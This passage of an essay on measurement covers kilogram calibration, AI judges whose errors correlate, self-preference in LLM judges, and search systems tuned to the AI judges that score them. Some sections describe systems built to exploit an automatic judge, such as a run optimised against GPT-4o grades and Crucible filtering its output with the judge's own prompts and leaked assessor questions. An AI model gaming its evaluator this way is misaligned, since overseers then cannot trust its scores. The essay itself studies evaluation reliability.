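| 2019 | −3.4 ± 11.8 | −39.9 ± 12.8 | 36.5 | −18.8 ± 7.5 |
| 2021 | +3.8 ± 11.2 | −46.3 ± 14.2 | 50.1 | −15.2 ± 7.4 |
| 2024 | +9.5 ± 11.8 | −18.5 ± 13.7 | 28.0 | −10.7 ± 6.4 |

In 2021 the gap was about 2.8 times the combined uncertainty of the two results. In 2024 it was about 1.5 times, partly because the PTB had found that its software for analysing X-ray spectra sometimes overestimated the background and so underestimated the oxygen on the spheres. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the mass of the surface layers, and the PTB's older data suggested that its 2019 and 2021 results had a similar error.

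The ten laboratories in the 2024 comparison passed the chi-squared test, with a score of 5.5 against a limit of 16.9. The test divides each laboratory's deviation by its uncertainty, squares the result and adds up the squares, so it tolerates large deviations from laboratories that claim little precision. Switzerland's balance was 40 µg below the reference value but added only about 0.6 to the score, while the NRC was 20 µg above it and added 2.9, more than half the total. The 2019 comparison had also passed, even though its two most precise results disagreed.

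The three silicon results in 2024 were also less independent than they look. Taiwan's laboratory measured only the surface layer of its sphere and took the volume, the atomic spacing and the average atomic mass from the PTB. Japan's laboratory relied partly on older measurements from the international project that had also supplied one of the PTB's spheres. China's laboratory, which used a variant of the Kibble balance, sent two weights whose results differed by 195 µg. Nobody found the cause, and the laboratory agreed to withdraw the result that was far from those of the other laboratories. That was probably the right choice, but it meant using agreement with other laboratories to decide which result to keep.

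The mean of the three reference values is −14.9 µg. The previous consensus value was −7 µg, and the CCM's rules allow it to limit each change to 5 µg to avoid abrupt shifts in the world's weights. It therefore set the latest value at 1 kg − 12 µg, with an uncertainty of 20 µg, from 1 March 2026. The mean has a calculated uncertainty of 4.7 µg. The CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains that the 20 µg figure reflects what a mature experiment can achieve and is wide enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement.

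The guide also describes the consensus value as equal to one kilogram by definition, so in practice the kilogram is partly a matter of convention again. It also still relies on metal cylinders, because the BIPM needs something steadier than the experiments to link one comparison to the next. The average of the experiments moved by about 30 µg between a trial in 2016 and the next comparison (CCM, 2022). The BIPM now uses three of its twelve working standards only once every five years, to reveal wear in the others. If all twelve drifted for a reason unrelated to use, the experiments could eventually expose the drift, which no measurement could do for the International Prototype.

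The CCM will stop using the consensus value once at least five experiments covering both methods are consistent, with stable results in two successive comparisons. At least three of the experiments must have uncertainties of 20 µg or less. The 2024 results seem close to meeting these criteria.

### Tal's defence of mutual correction

To make a kilogram from the Planck constant, a laboratory needs a detailed model of its Kibble balance or silicon sphere. It tests that model partly by comparing its kilogram with other laboratories' kilograms, which depend on those laboratories' own models. In *Calibration*, the philosopher Tal (2017) argues that calibration is modelling of this kind. An instrument produces only an indication, such as a voltage. Scientists turn it into a measurement by building a model of how the indication arises, deriving predictions from the model and testing them. The measurement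 result is the range of values that makes the models predict well and agree with one another. Tal also argues that calibration doesn't strictly need a measurement standard, though standards help keep a large network of instruments consistent.

On this view, mutual dependence is harmless because the models make predictions that can fail, and scientists can correct any part of the network without assuming that some other part is perfect. The PTB's mistake fits this account well. The laboratories' results disagreed, the PTB found a specific fault in its analysis, and the same fault helped to explain its earlier results. There is still a risk that laboratories look hardest for mistakes when their results are out of line. The PTB has also tried and failed to find out why its two travelling weights have given results that differ by 14 to 24 µg in all three comparisons.

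The kilogram also shows why consistency among measurements is not enough to establish that they are correct. Before 2014 the BIPM had reconciled its working standards with one another, yet they were off by 35 µg. Experimenters can also make any set of results consistent by widening the uncertainties, as the CCM and its colleagues did in 2017 and again with the consensus value. This honestly acknowledged that they didn't know which experiments were wrong, but the resulting agreement is no evidence that any of them is right. Tal's account allows for this because it requires models to predict well as well as cohere. The strongest support for the new kilogram comes from narrow predictions made with a balance and a sphere, whose errors have mostly different causes.

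### What a traceable measurement leaves open

A chain of calibrations also depends on people being clear about what they are measuring. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) stresses the definition of the quantity and the conditions under which a calibration is valid. A steel kilogram takes up about 80 cubic centimetres more than a platinum-iridium one, so ordinary air buoys it up more and it appears nearly 0.1 grams lighter on a balance, although the two masses are equal. Even with perfectly calibrated weights, someone who confuses mass with apparent weight in air will make an error thousands of times larger than the uncertainty of the consensus value.

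Traceability cannot establish whether mass is the right thing to measure. A clinic can trace its scale to the Planck constant and still be mistaken in using body weight to judge how healthy its patients are. Because every link in the chain only compares one mass with another, the clinic could improve every calibration without discovering its mistake. A company would have the same problem if it calibrated each new AI judge against the previous one, in a chain leading back to a panel of doctors, or if it had each AI model certify its successor. If the doctors had graded answers for accuracy, the company would need to study patients to learn whether they acted on the answers safely.

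## Panels of AI judges that share errors

A balance and a silicon sphere can be used to check each other because their errors mostly have different causes. Developers who cannot afford human graders often try something similar with AI judges, giving the same items to several judges, taking the average or majority verdict, and treating close agreement as a sign that the verdicts are right. That agreement is weaker evidence if the judges make the same mistakes.

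Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 10 percent of yes-or-no items. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer, so the judges agree on 82 percent. If they go wrong on exactly the same items, they agree on 100 percent. In general the agreement rate is

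*A* = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*q*,

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *q* is the share of items on which both judges are wrong. If the judges' accuracy stays the same, agreement can rise only when *q* rises, so all of the extra agreement comes from shared mistakes.

The pair that agrees less is much more useful. When the independent judges agree, they are wrong about 1.2 percent of the time (1 item in 82), versus 10 percent for either judge alone. They disagree on 18 percent of the items, and a company that paid a doctor to settle those would cut its errors from 10 percent of all items to 1 percent. The judges that always agree would send no items to the doctor, and 10 percent of their verdicts would still be wrong.

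An agreement rate is also weak evidence of accuracy. Two judges could agree 82 percent of the time if each is right 90 percent of the time, if one is perfect and the other is right 82 percent of the time, or if each is wrong on half the items, mostly the same ones.

### Medical tests without a perfect reference

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they have two imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. For an AI judge, sensitivity is the share of flawed answers it flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers it passes.

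If everyone in a population takes both tests, each person falls into one of four groups, depending on whether both tests, only the first, only the second or neither flagged them. The four shares add up to 100 percent, so the data supply three free numbers. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence of the disease (*π*), two sensitivities (*Se*) and two specificities (*Sp*). If the tests' errors are independent once we know a person's true state, the share of people whom both tests flag is

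*π* *Se*₁ *Se*₂ + (1 − *π*)(1 − *Sp*₁)(1 − *Sp*₂),

and the other groups have similar equations. Three equations cannot determine five unknowns.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by using two populations with different prevalences, which gives six free numbers. If each test works equally well in both populations, the second prevalence is the only new unknown, so there are also six unknowns.

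To see how the second population helps, suppose two AI judges look for flaws in two batches of answers and produce these results.

| | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% |
| Batch B | 9% | 9% | 9% | 73% |

Batch A could come from two judges that are each right 90 percent of the time, with half the answers flawed. It could equally come from a perfect first judge and a second one that is right 82 percent of the time. Batch B rules out the perfect judge. If the first judge were perfect, 18 percent of batch B would be flawed and the second judge would have caught only half of those flaws, although it caught 82 percent of the flaws in batch A. Two judges that are right 90 percent of the time fit both batches, provided that 10 percent of batch B is flawed. (A mirror-image solution remains in which both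 judges are nearly always wrong, but anyone who believes the judges do better than chance can discard it.)

The method fails when the judges' errors are correlated given the true state, meaning that among flawed answers, or among sound ones, one judge is more likely to make a mistake when the other does. Suppose both judges are right 90 percent of the time but always make the same mistakes. They would both flag 50 percent of batch A and 18 percent of batch B, and they would never disagree. The only sensible solution to Hui and Walter's equations would then be that both judges are perfect and 18 percent of batch B is flawed, when the true figure is 10 percent.

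Allowing for correlation between the judges' errors adds at least two unknowns, one for flawed answers and one for sound ones. Testing more batches does not help if the judges behave the same way on all of them, because every batch then mixes the same two patterns of verdicts, one for each kind of answer. The first two batches already determine which mixtures are possible. A third adds only one number, its position among those mixtures, and we need that number to work out the third batch's own share of flawed answers. The missing information has to come from outside the panel, for instance from human labels for some of the answers.

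AI judges may also break the assumption that sensitivity is the same in both populations. A developer could get the two different flaw rates that the method needs by taking one batch from a weak model and the other from a strong one. But the strong model's flaws would probably be subtler, so both judges would miss more of them.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge can also share errors with the system it grades, most obviously when the two are the same model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in medicine in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown in random order with the models' names removed. In a second experiment, the same models conducted and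 judged 200 simulated consultations, with a model from another family playing the patient. The study covered 13,760 judgments.

Counting how often a judge prefers its own answer would be misleading, because that answer may be better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of the competing ones, but the other judges also put Opus first. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. They took the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank its own model gave it. If the others placed an answer fifth on average and its own model placed it third, the result is +2.

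All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven.

| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Comparisons won in its own ranking | Self-preference in positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
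| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

The two Qwen models lost most of their comparisons even in their own rankings, so counting wins alone would have made them look impartial. The average effect was smaller in the simulated consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

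Hiding the authors' names made little difference to the judges' self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Removing the grading criteria didn't reduce it. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it cites.

This method compares judges only with one another, so it cannot detect a preference they all share. The panel as a whole ranked longer answers higher, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. The extra length may have contained useful detail or only padding. The method also can't show which is right when a model and the rest of the panel disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol may overrate its own answers by almost three places, or the other seven may underrate them. Doctors could help settle this, but their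 blinded review was still incomplete when the study appeared.

Averaging over several judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks fourth in the published averages, but falls to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, if we exclude each model's judgment of itself. Using a single judge would not reduce self-preference at all. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models were the most common judges in medical benchmarking.

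In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-preference from quality. They counted how often a model chose its own answer over an equally good one, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include its own answers. Across 20 models, the more capable ones were not generally less biased.

To decide which answers were equally good, however, Yang and colleagues used two more AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, although the two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. If both judges undervalue a strength that a third model correctly recognises in its own answers, that model's justified preference for those answers will look like bias. As an outside check, three human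 experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and the automatic method matched their groupings on 79.8 percent of pairs, most of which were chosen to be difficult. That is a respectable result, but in the remaining fifth of pairs, real differences in quality could still be mistaken for self-preference.

Leaving out a model's vote for itself doesn't help if the model learned from one of the other judges. Developers often train a smaller model on answers that a larger one wrote, and the smaller model picks up its teacher's habits. If the teacher later grades the student, it may reward those habits. Li and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and studied three cases: the judge wrote the training data, the judge and the model that wrote the data are related by descent, or they belong to the same family. The student and the judge can come from different companies, so a developer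 who wants to avoid preference leakage needs to know where the training data came from, which few companies publish in detail.

### Errors shared across providers

Using judges from several companies solves less of the problem when their models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a resume-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since some wrong options are more plausible than others.

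Models that shared an architecture or a provider made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Goel and colleagues (2025) reported a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a similarity measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A panel made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less varied than the list of companies suggests.

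In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with labels from 100 people for each question. Kohli estimated that, because the judges shared errors, the nine provided about as much information as two independent ones.

A standard formula gives a sense of how strong the correlation has to be. If all the judges have errors of the same size and every pair has correlation *ρ*, then averaging *n* judges is as good as averaging

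*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when *ρ* is about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would still be worth less than 2.3, and so would a million.

Part of this correlation may come from the questions rather than any connection between the models, since even unrelated models will fail together on questions that are hard for everyone. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, adjusted for question difficulty using 27,842 test items. The median chance-corrected agreement between models was 0.498 before the adjustment, and the median remaining correlation was −0.018 after it. In a separate panel of ten systems, a small positive correlation across families remained. Zinner concludes that high raw agreement alone is not evidence of a hidden monoculture.

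This is a fair warning against reading too much into raw agreement, but it doesn't solve the problem for someone who relies on a panel. If the panel's members all fail on hard items, their agreement gives no warning of those errors, whatever the cause. The adjustment also estimates each item's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same outdated drug dose, the question about that drug would look difficult, and the adjustment would remove the error we were trying to find.

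Zinner also grouped 127 models from six developers by which items they failed on, and the groups were almost unrelated to who had made the models. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that a shared provider makes errors more similar, though the two studies used different data and only Zinner's adjusted for difficulty in this way. Neither study supports counting companies to measure how independent a panel's judges are.

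Even fairly independent judges can fail together if they all work from the same faulty material. In Zinner's follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), eight AI systems tried to repair corrupted inputs. In one condition all eight received the same corrupted version, and in the other each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. Their average failure rate barely changed, from 59.2 percent with separate versions to 59.9 percent with a shared one. But the share of items on which all eight failed rose from 4.6 to 7.0 percent, an increase that a developer looking only at average accuracy would have missed. The study did not meet all the criteria it had set in advance for confirming its hypothesis, so this result is only suggestive.

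### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

Peer review at scientific conferences is a more realistic test, because human committees have already judged the same papers. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared panels of up to eight models from different families with the recorded human judgments on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. They followed each paper through the independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the final decision by the area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews.

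Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores agreed with each other, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. The panel was therefore much worse than tests of the individual models would have suggested. Wei and colleagues also found that the eight models' combined reviews missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

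When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues also had nine AI systems act as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read the original human reviews. The comparison somewhat favors the human reviews, since the conference had used them to reach its decision. It still shows that nine systems can be unanimous because they all read the same reviews.

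People's judgments also become more alike when they discuss them. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes an experiment with panels that assessed research grants. After discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed more with one another, but different panels agreed less. In a second experiment, with 65 medical proposals, two panels agreed no better after discussion than when the organisers averaged the reviewers' scores. Agreement among people or models should therefore count for less when they reach it by reading one another's opinions than when they reach it separately.

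Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and instructions not to conform. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores.

These results measure agreement with human reviewers, who are often wrong. If the committees undervalued a certain kind of paper and the models rated it correctly, all eight models would appear to make the same error. The main measure of missed weaknesses also doesn't count problems that only the models noticed. It relies partly on automated assessments, which Wei and colleagues checked against human annotations. The panel may therefore be somewhat better than the figures suggest, but we can't determine by how much from human judgments alone.

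A smaller study, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 300 submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had rated papers chosen for talks higher than those accepted only as posters, but none of the three models reproduced this difference. The choice of talks depends on more than scientific quality, so this may reflect different priorities rather than a failure to recognise good work.

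King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews are now better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews that well-paid human experts wrote and that editors and authors considered unusually good. The geneticist Heng Li objects that one of those measures was circular, because it used ChatGPT to compare the human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, found that many of the roughly 20 papers on the subject also used AI to judge the reviews.

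King and Worthington also asked former journal editors which reviews they preferred, and this evidence doesn't depend on an AI judge. Li replies that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to judge a review's scientific depth. That would explain why they might miss a shallow review, but not why they would prefer AI reviews, unless AI reviews look more thorough. Authors know their own papers best, although they have an interest in reviews that ask for few changes. Li describes two surveys of authors, with conflicting results. In one, authors rated human reviews higher on nearly everything except clarity and politeness. In the other, from a conference that gave every paper an AI review, authors preferred the AI reviews on more of the criteria but complained of nitpicking and weak judgment of the big picture.

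### What mixing model families fixes

A panel is most useful for finding the items that a person should check. *ReviewMap* (2026) had a panel of three models label 470 peer-review comments by the kind of judgment each one made, and compared the results with labels from five people. The models disagreed with each other on 69 comments, which included 30 of the 47 cases where the panel differed from the people. Checking only these comments, about 15 percent of the total, could therefore have caught 64 percent of the mismatches. The other 17 mismatches were among the 401 comments on which the models were unanimous, so comparing the models with each other could not have revealed them.

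Mixing model families in a panel also exposes differences in how strict the judges are. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Four gave at least a weak acceptance to 80 to 99 percent of the papers, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet did so for only 7 to 17 percent. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) gave four models 200 articles that leading journals had published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of them, and another did so for all of them. A developer can conclude from such disagreement that at least some of the reviewers are wrong.

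Reviewers can disagree widely without their errors being independent. A lenient reviewer and a harsh one can disagree about nearly every paper and still overlook the same flaw in the statistics. Averaging their scores, or putting them on a common scale, adjusts for the difference in severity but does not reveal the flaw they both missed.

How closely judges agree also depends on the task. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models from different companies judged whether a review had found an error that the researchers had inserted into a paper. The models had a description of each error, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 on machine-learning papers. When similar models judged whether other criticisms of the papers were valid, without an answer key, the correlations fell to between 0.37 and 0.53. Testing a panel on questions with known answers may therefore mislead a developer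 about how it will behave on questions without them.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) warns that close agreement with human scores does not rule out a systematic bias towards certain kinds of language. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average human score on 504 conference papers than individual human reviewers did. However, it measured only the distance between scores, so a reviewer that gave every paper a middling score could also do well.

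Developers can at least avoid adding to the correlation. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* considers a journal that gives its two human reviewers the same AI report. Both may repeat its mistakes and examine the same parts of the manuscript, so the editor learns less from having two reviewers. It may be better to give the report to only one of them. AI judges can likewise record their verdicts before seeing the others'. That would prevent the convergence Wei and colleagues observed, but the eight models' errors were already correlated in their first, independent reviews.

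## Search engines tuned to the AI judge that scores them

Two AI judges can share errors because they learned from similar data. A developer can create the same problem more directly by building a judge, or something similar, into the system that the judge will later score. Search engineers now do this because it often makes their engines better.

### From human assessors to UMBRELA

Researchers usually compare search engines on a test collection, which *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) describes as a set of documents, a set of information needs called topics, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Nobody can read a web-sized collection, so the organisers of a competition pool the top results from all the entrants and have assessors grade only those. The best-known competition is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST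 has organised for more than thirty years.

The grades determine each engine's score. A common score is nDCG, in which a document of grade *g* at position *i* typically adds *g*/log₂(*i* + 1) to the total, so relevant documents count for more near the top. Dividing this total by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1.

UMBRELA is an open-source tool that uses a language model to grade search results. It copies a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing, where models have graded results alongside expert human labellers since late 2022. The model is prompted to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is. It gives a grade from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and at least partly answering it).

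*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) tested UMBRELA on 77 runs, or sets of results, that 19 teams submitted to TREC 2024. NIST's assessors graded the pooled passages for 27 topics, and UMBRELA graded the same passages using GPT-4o. The researchers compared the two resulting rankings of the runs using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 − 2*D*, where *D* is the share of pairs of runs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. When runs were scored by nDCG on their top 20 results, τ was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed about fewer than 6 percent of pairs. Having assessors correct UMBRELA's grades, or grade only the passages it had not rejected, brought no clear benefit. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA can replace fully manual grading when the aim is to rank runs.

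UMBRELA graded more leniently than the assessors. For an average topic, the assessors gave the lowest grade to 172 of 332 passages, and UMBRELA gave it to 108. On single topics τ averaged only 0.55, so the good overall figure came from averaging over topics. Averaging would not remove a consistent preference for one kind of engine.

### Agreement about the best engines

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that bad engines inflate the figure, because any evaluator can tell a bad engine from a good one. Across the 75 runs in their analysis τ was 0.89, but among the 20 that people had ranked highest it was 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about 24 percent of those pairs differently. A researcher with a new engine usually wants to know whether it beats the best existing ones, which depends only on the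 top of the ranking.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the best engines have similar scores and with only 27 topics chance alone will reorder some of them. A second group of human assessors might have disagreed with the first nearly as often, but Upadhyay and colleagues did not have the time or budget to test this. The 0.51 is a good reason not to rely on UMBRELA to choose among the top engines, but we can't tell from it whether another person would have done better.

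The WaterlooClarke team designed one run, uwc1, to exploit an automatic judge. The team pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted the resulting order. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the assessors' grades.

The next year's results favour automatic judging. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble judge that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. On 22 topics, the ensemble and NIST's assessors ranked the same 20 of 46 runs highest. They disagreed about the order of 18 of the 190 pairs among those 20, which gives a τ of about 0.81, even though eight of the 20 used a generative model in the search process. Among the top ten, τ was again only about 0.51.

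However, the people and the models graded by more similar methods than in 2024. Both graded a passage by how many sub-questions it covered from a list, and GPT-4.1 had drafted the lists before people edited them. They also agreed much less about individual passages. In a separate task, five groups submitted automatic grades, and the best entries matched the assessors' grades only 30 to 34 percent of the time.

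### The co-adaptation spiral

These comparisons validate a judge on engines that already exist. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Laura Dietz, 2026) describes how that validation can stop holding through what Dietz calls the co-adaptation spiral.

The process begins when researchers find that an AI judge agrees with human assessors about a set of search engines, most of which don't use such a judge themselves. Other researchers then adopt the judge because it is fast and cheap. Developers find that it is also useful for building engines, since it can reorder search results, filter training data or label new data. Human assessors confirm that the resulting engines are better.

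As more developers tune their engines to the judge, the engines in the competition stop resembling the ones researchers tested it on. A high score then depends on both how useful an engine's results are and how closely the engine follows the judge, so a worse engine can win by following the judge more closely. If companies and researchers copy the winner, the next competition will contain more engines like it. All of this can happen without cheating. Dietz presents the spread of inferior engines as a risk and gives no example.

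She illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by keywords. If we defined the relevant documents as BM25's own top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score. An engine that promoted a better document from BM25's 21st place would lose points for it.

AI judges and ranking methods both predict how relevant a document is. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight existing rerankers, models that reorder an initial list of search results, as judges. These judges matched or beat the AI judge UMBRELA in roughly 40 to 50 percent of comparisons with human assessors, but each tended to rate its own results highest.

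In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024), who works at NIST and co-wrote the UMBRELA study, argues that a model that writes the reference grades limits how well any engine can score. If an engine finds a relevant document that the model fails to recognise, the engine loses points for a correct result. This would happen even if the engine and the judge had nothing in common.

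### Reranking with the judge

The early gains in Dietz's spiral are real. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every entrant adopted UMBRELA. They sorted each TREC 2024 run by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the sorted runs with both those grades and the human assessors'. The sorting consistently improved the runs by the assessors' grades. WaterlooClarke had seen a similar gain in the competition itself, where reranking the organisers' baseline with a language model moved it from ninth place to fourth by human grades.

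Scores based on UMBRELA's grades rose much more than those based on human assessors' grades. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors'. The high UMBRELA scores follow almost directly from how nDCG works. A run sorted by UMBRELA's grades already has its documents in the best order under those grades, so it scores below 1 only if it missed some highly graded documents.

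The table gives Kendall's τ between the automatic and human rankings before and after the sorting.

| Runs compared | As submitted | Sorted by UMBRELA's grades |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The negative figure comes from only five runs, which make ten pairs, and the rankings disagreed about seven of them. Among the top 20, agreement was already poor and the sorting reduced it only slightly. Agreement fell more across the top 60, where UMBRELA had previously separated good runs from mediocre ones quite well. Part of that drop may have occurred because sorting all the runs by the same rule made them more alike. The simulation is a worst case, because the runs were sorted by exactly the same grades later used to score them. A real entrant would have to run the judge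 independently, although UMBRELA's public prompt makes this easy.

*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a real entry with a milder form of the problem. Its ranking formula gave half the weight to UMBRELA grades from two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-14B. The team chose the weights by testing against three sets of model-written grades, two of which came from those same models. A GPT model later reordered the top results. This raised nDCG for the top ten from 0.574 to 0.627 when a GPT judge graded the results, but lowered it from 0.635 to 0.620 when Qwen graded them.

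The official scoring counted a document as relevant if UMBRELA graded it 2 or higher, and only about 46 percent of the documents the team submitted met this standard. This is a different measure from nDCG, but the result is far below the near-perfect scores in the simulation. The entry's written answers also show that a judge's errors do not always favour systems that contain a similar judge. Human assessors credited the answers with 46 percent of the essential facts, while the automatic judge credited them with 8 percent.

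### Evaluation secrets

Organisers can try to protect an evaluation by keeping parts of it secret. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what a system could gain by knowing those parts. Their task required systems to write reports with citations. For each of 19 requests, human assessors had listed the facts a good report should contain, called nuggets, as questions with answers. They did this without help from AI. A judge called AutoARGUE, running on Llama 3.3, checked whether each sentence in a report covered a nugget and whether the cited document supported that sentence.

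The researchers built a system, Crucible, that guesses nuggets and writes sentences to answer them. They then gave it information about how it would be scored. When Crucible used AutoARGUE's prompts to discard sentences that would fail, the share of supported citations rose by 18 to 33 percent, depending on the filter and the length of the report. When it received the assessors' nuggets instead of guessing, it covered 44 to 59 percent more of them. With both advantages, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

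Like a student who has seen the exam questions, a system that has the assessors' questions can be expected to score well. These questions were a human anchor, but they stopped working as a test once the system had them. A system may not even need a leak. Without any inside information, Crucible came up with one of the assessors' own questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson.

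It is less clear whether the reports got better. The authors compared two reports on one request and could not agree which contained more relevant facts, though one of them trusted the filtered report's citations more. They also entered TREC 2025, where filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 in a task scored by AutoARGUE, and the different approaches all finished between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. A comparison across two tasks is only rough evidence, but it suggests that people could still tell the methods apart after the automatic judge no longer could.

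A judge can resist this particular attack. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated nuggets automatically from source documents and found that this grounding, combined with a model from a different family than Crucible's (Claude instead of Llama), protected their evaluation. Rankings based on their nuggets correlated at τ = 0.73 with rankings based on human-written nuggets, but only at 0.51 with a fully manual evaluation. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a short companion to Dietz's paper, responds to defences of this kind by arguing that system developers can adopt anything a judge uses. Switching model families therefore probably helps only until entrants switch too.

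### Four conditions and an expiry

Dietz proposes four conditions under which researchers can keep using AI judges. The judge and the system should be independent, with no shared model family, prompts or training signals. The judge should answer narrow questions, such as whether a report contains a certain fact, instead of giving an overall grade. The evaluation should rest on human material that a language model could not reproduce from the query alone. Finally, people should check the judge again in every cycle, using new systems and new human material.

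Organisers can arrange everything on this list except independence, which depends on what the entrants build. They could ban judge-like components, but that would rule out a technique that improves search. Narrow questions are not enough, since AutoARGUE uses them and Crucible still reached near-perfect scores. Dietz also acknowledges that people find it increasingly hard to write material that a model cannot guess. Organisers therefore have to rely mostly on the repeated human checks.

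On this view, a judge's validation covers only the datasets, human judgments and kind of systems on which researchers tested it, and any other use is an extrapolation. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) offers a judge that can score future systems "without requiring new assessor effort", after its rankings correlated well with human ones on past entries. The judge may keep working for years, but we can't tell from those entries when it will stop. Its validation no longer applies once the systems change, which could happen within months or not at all.

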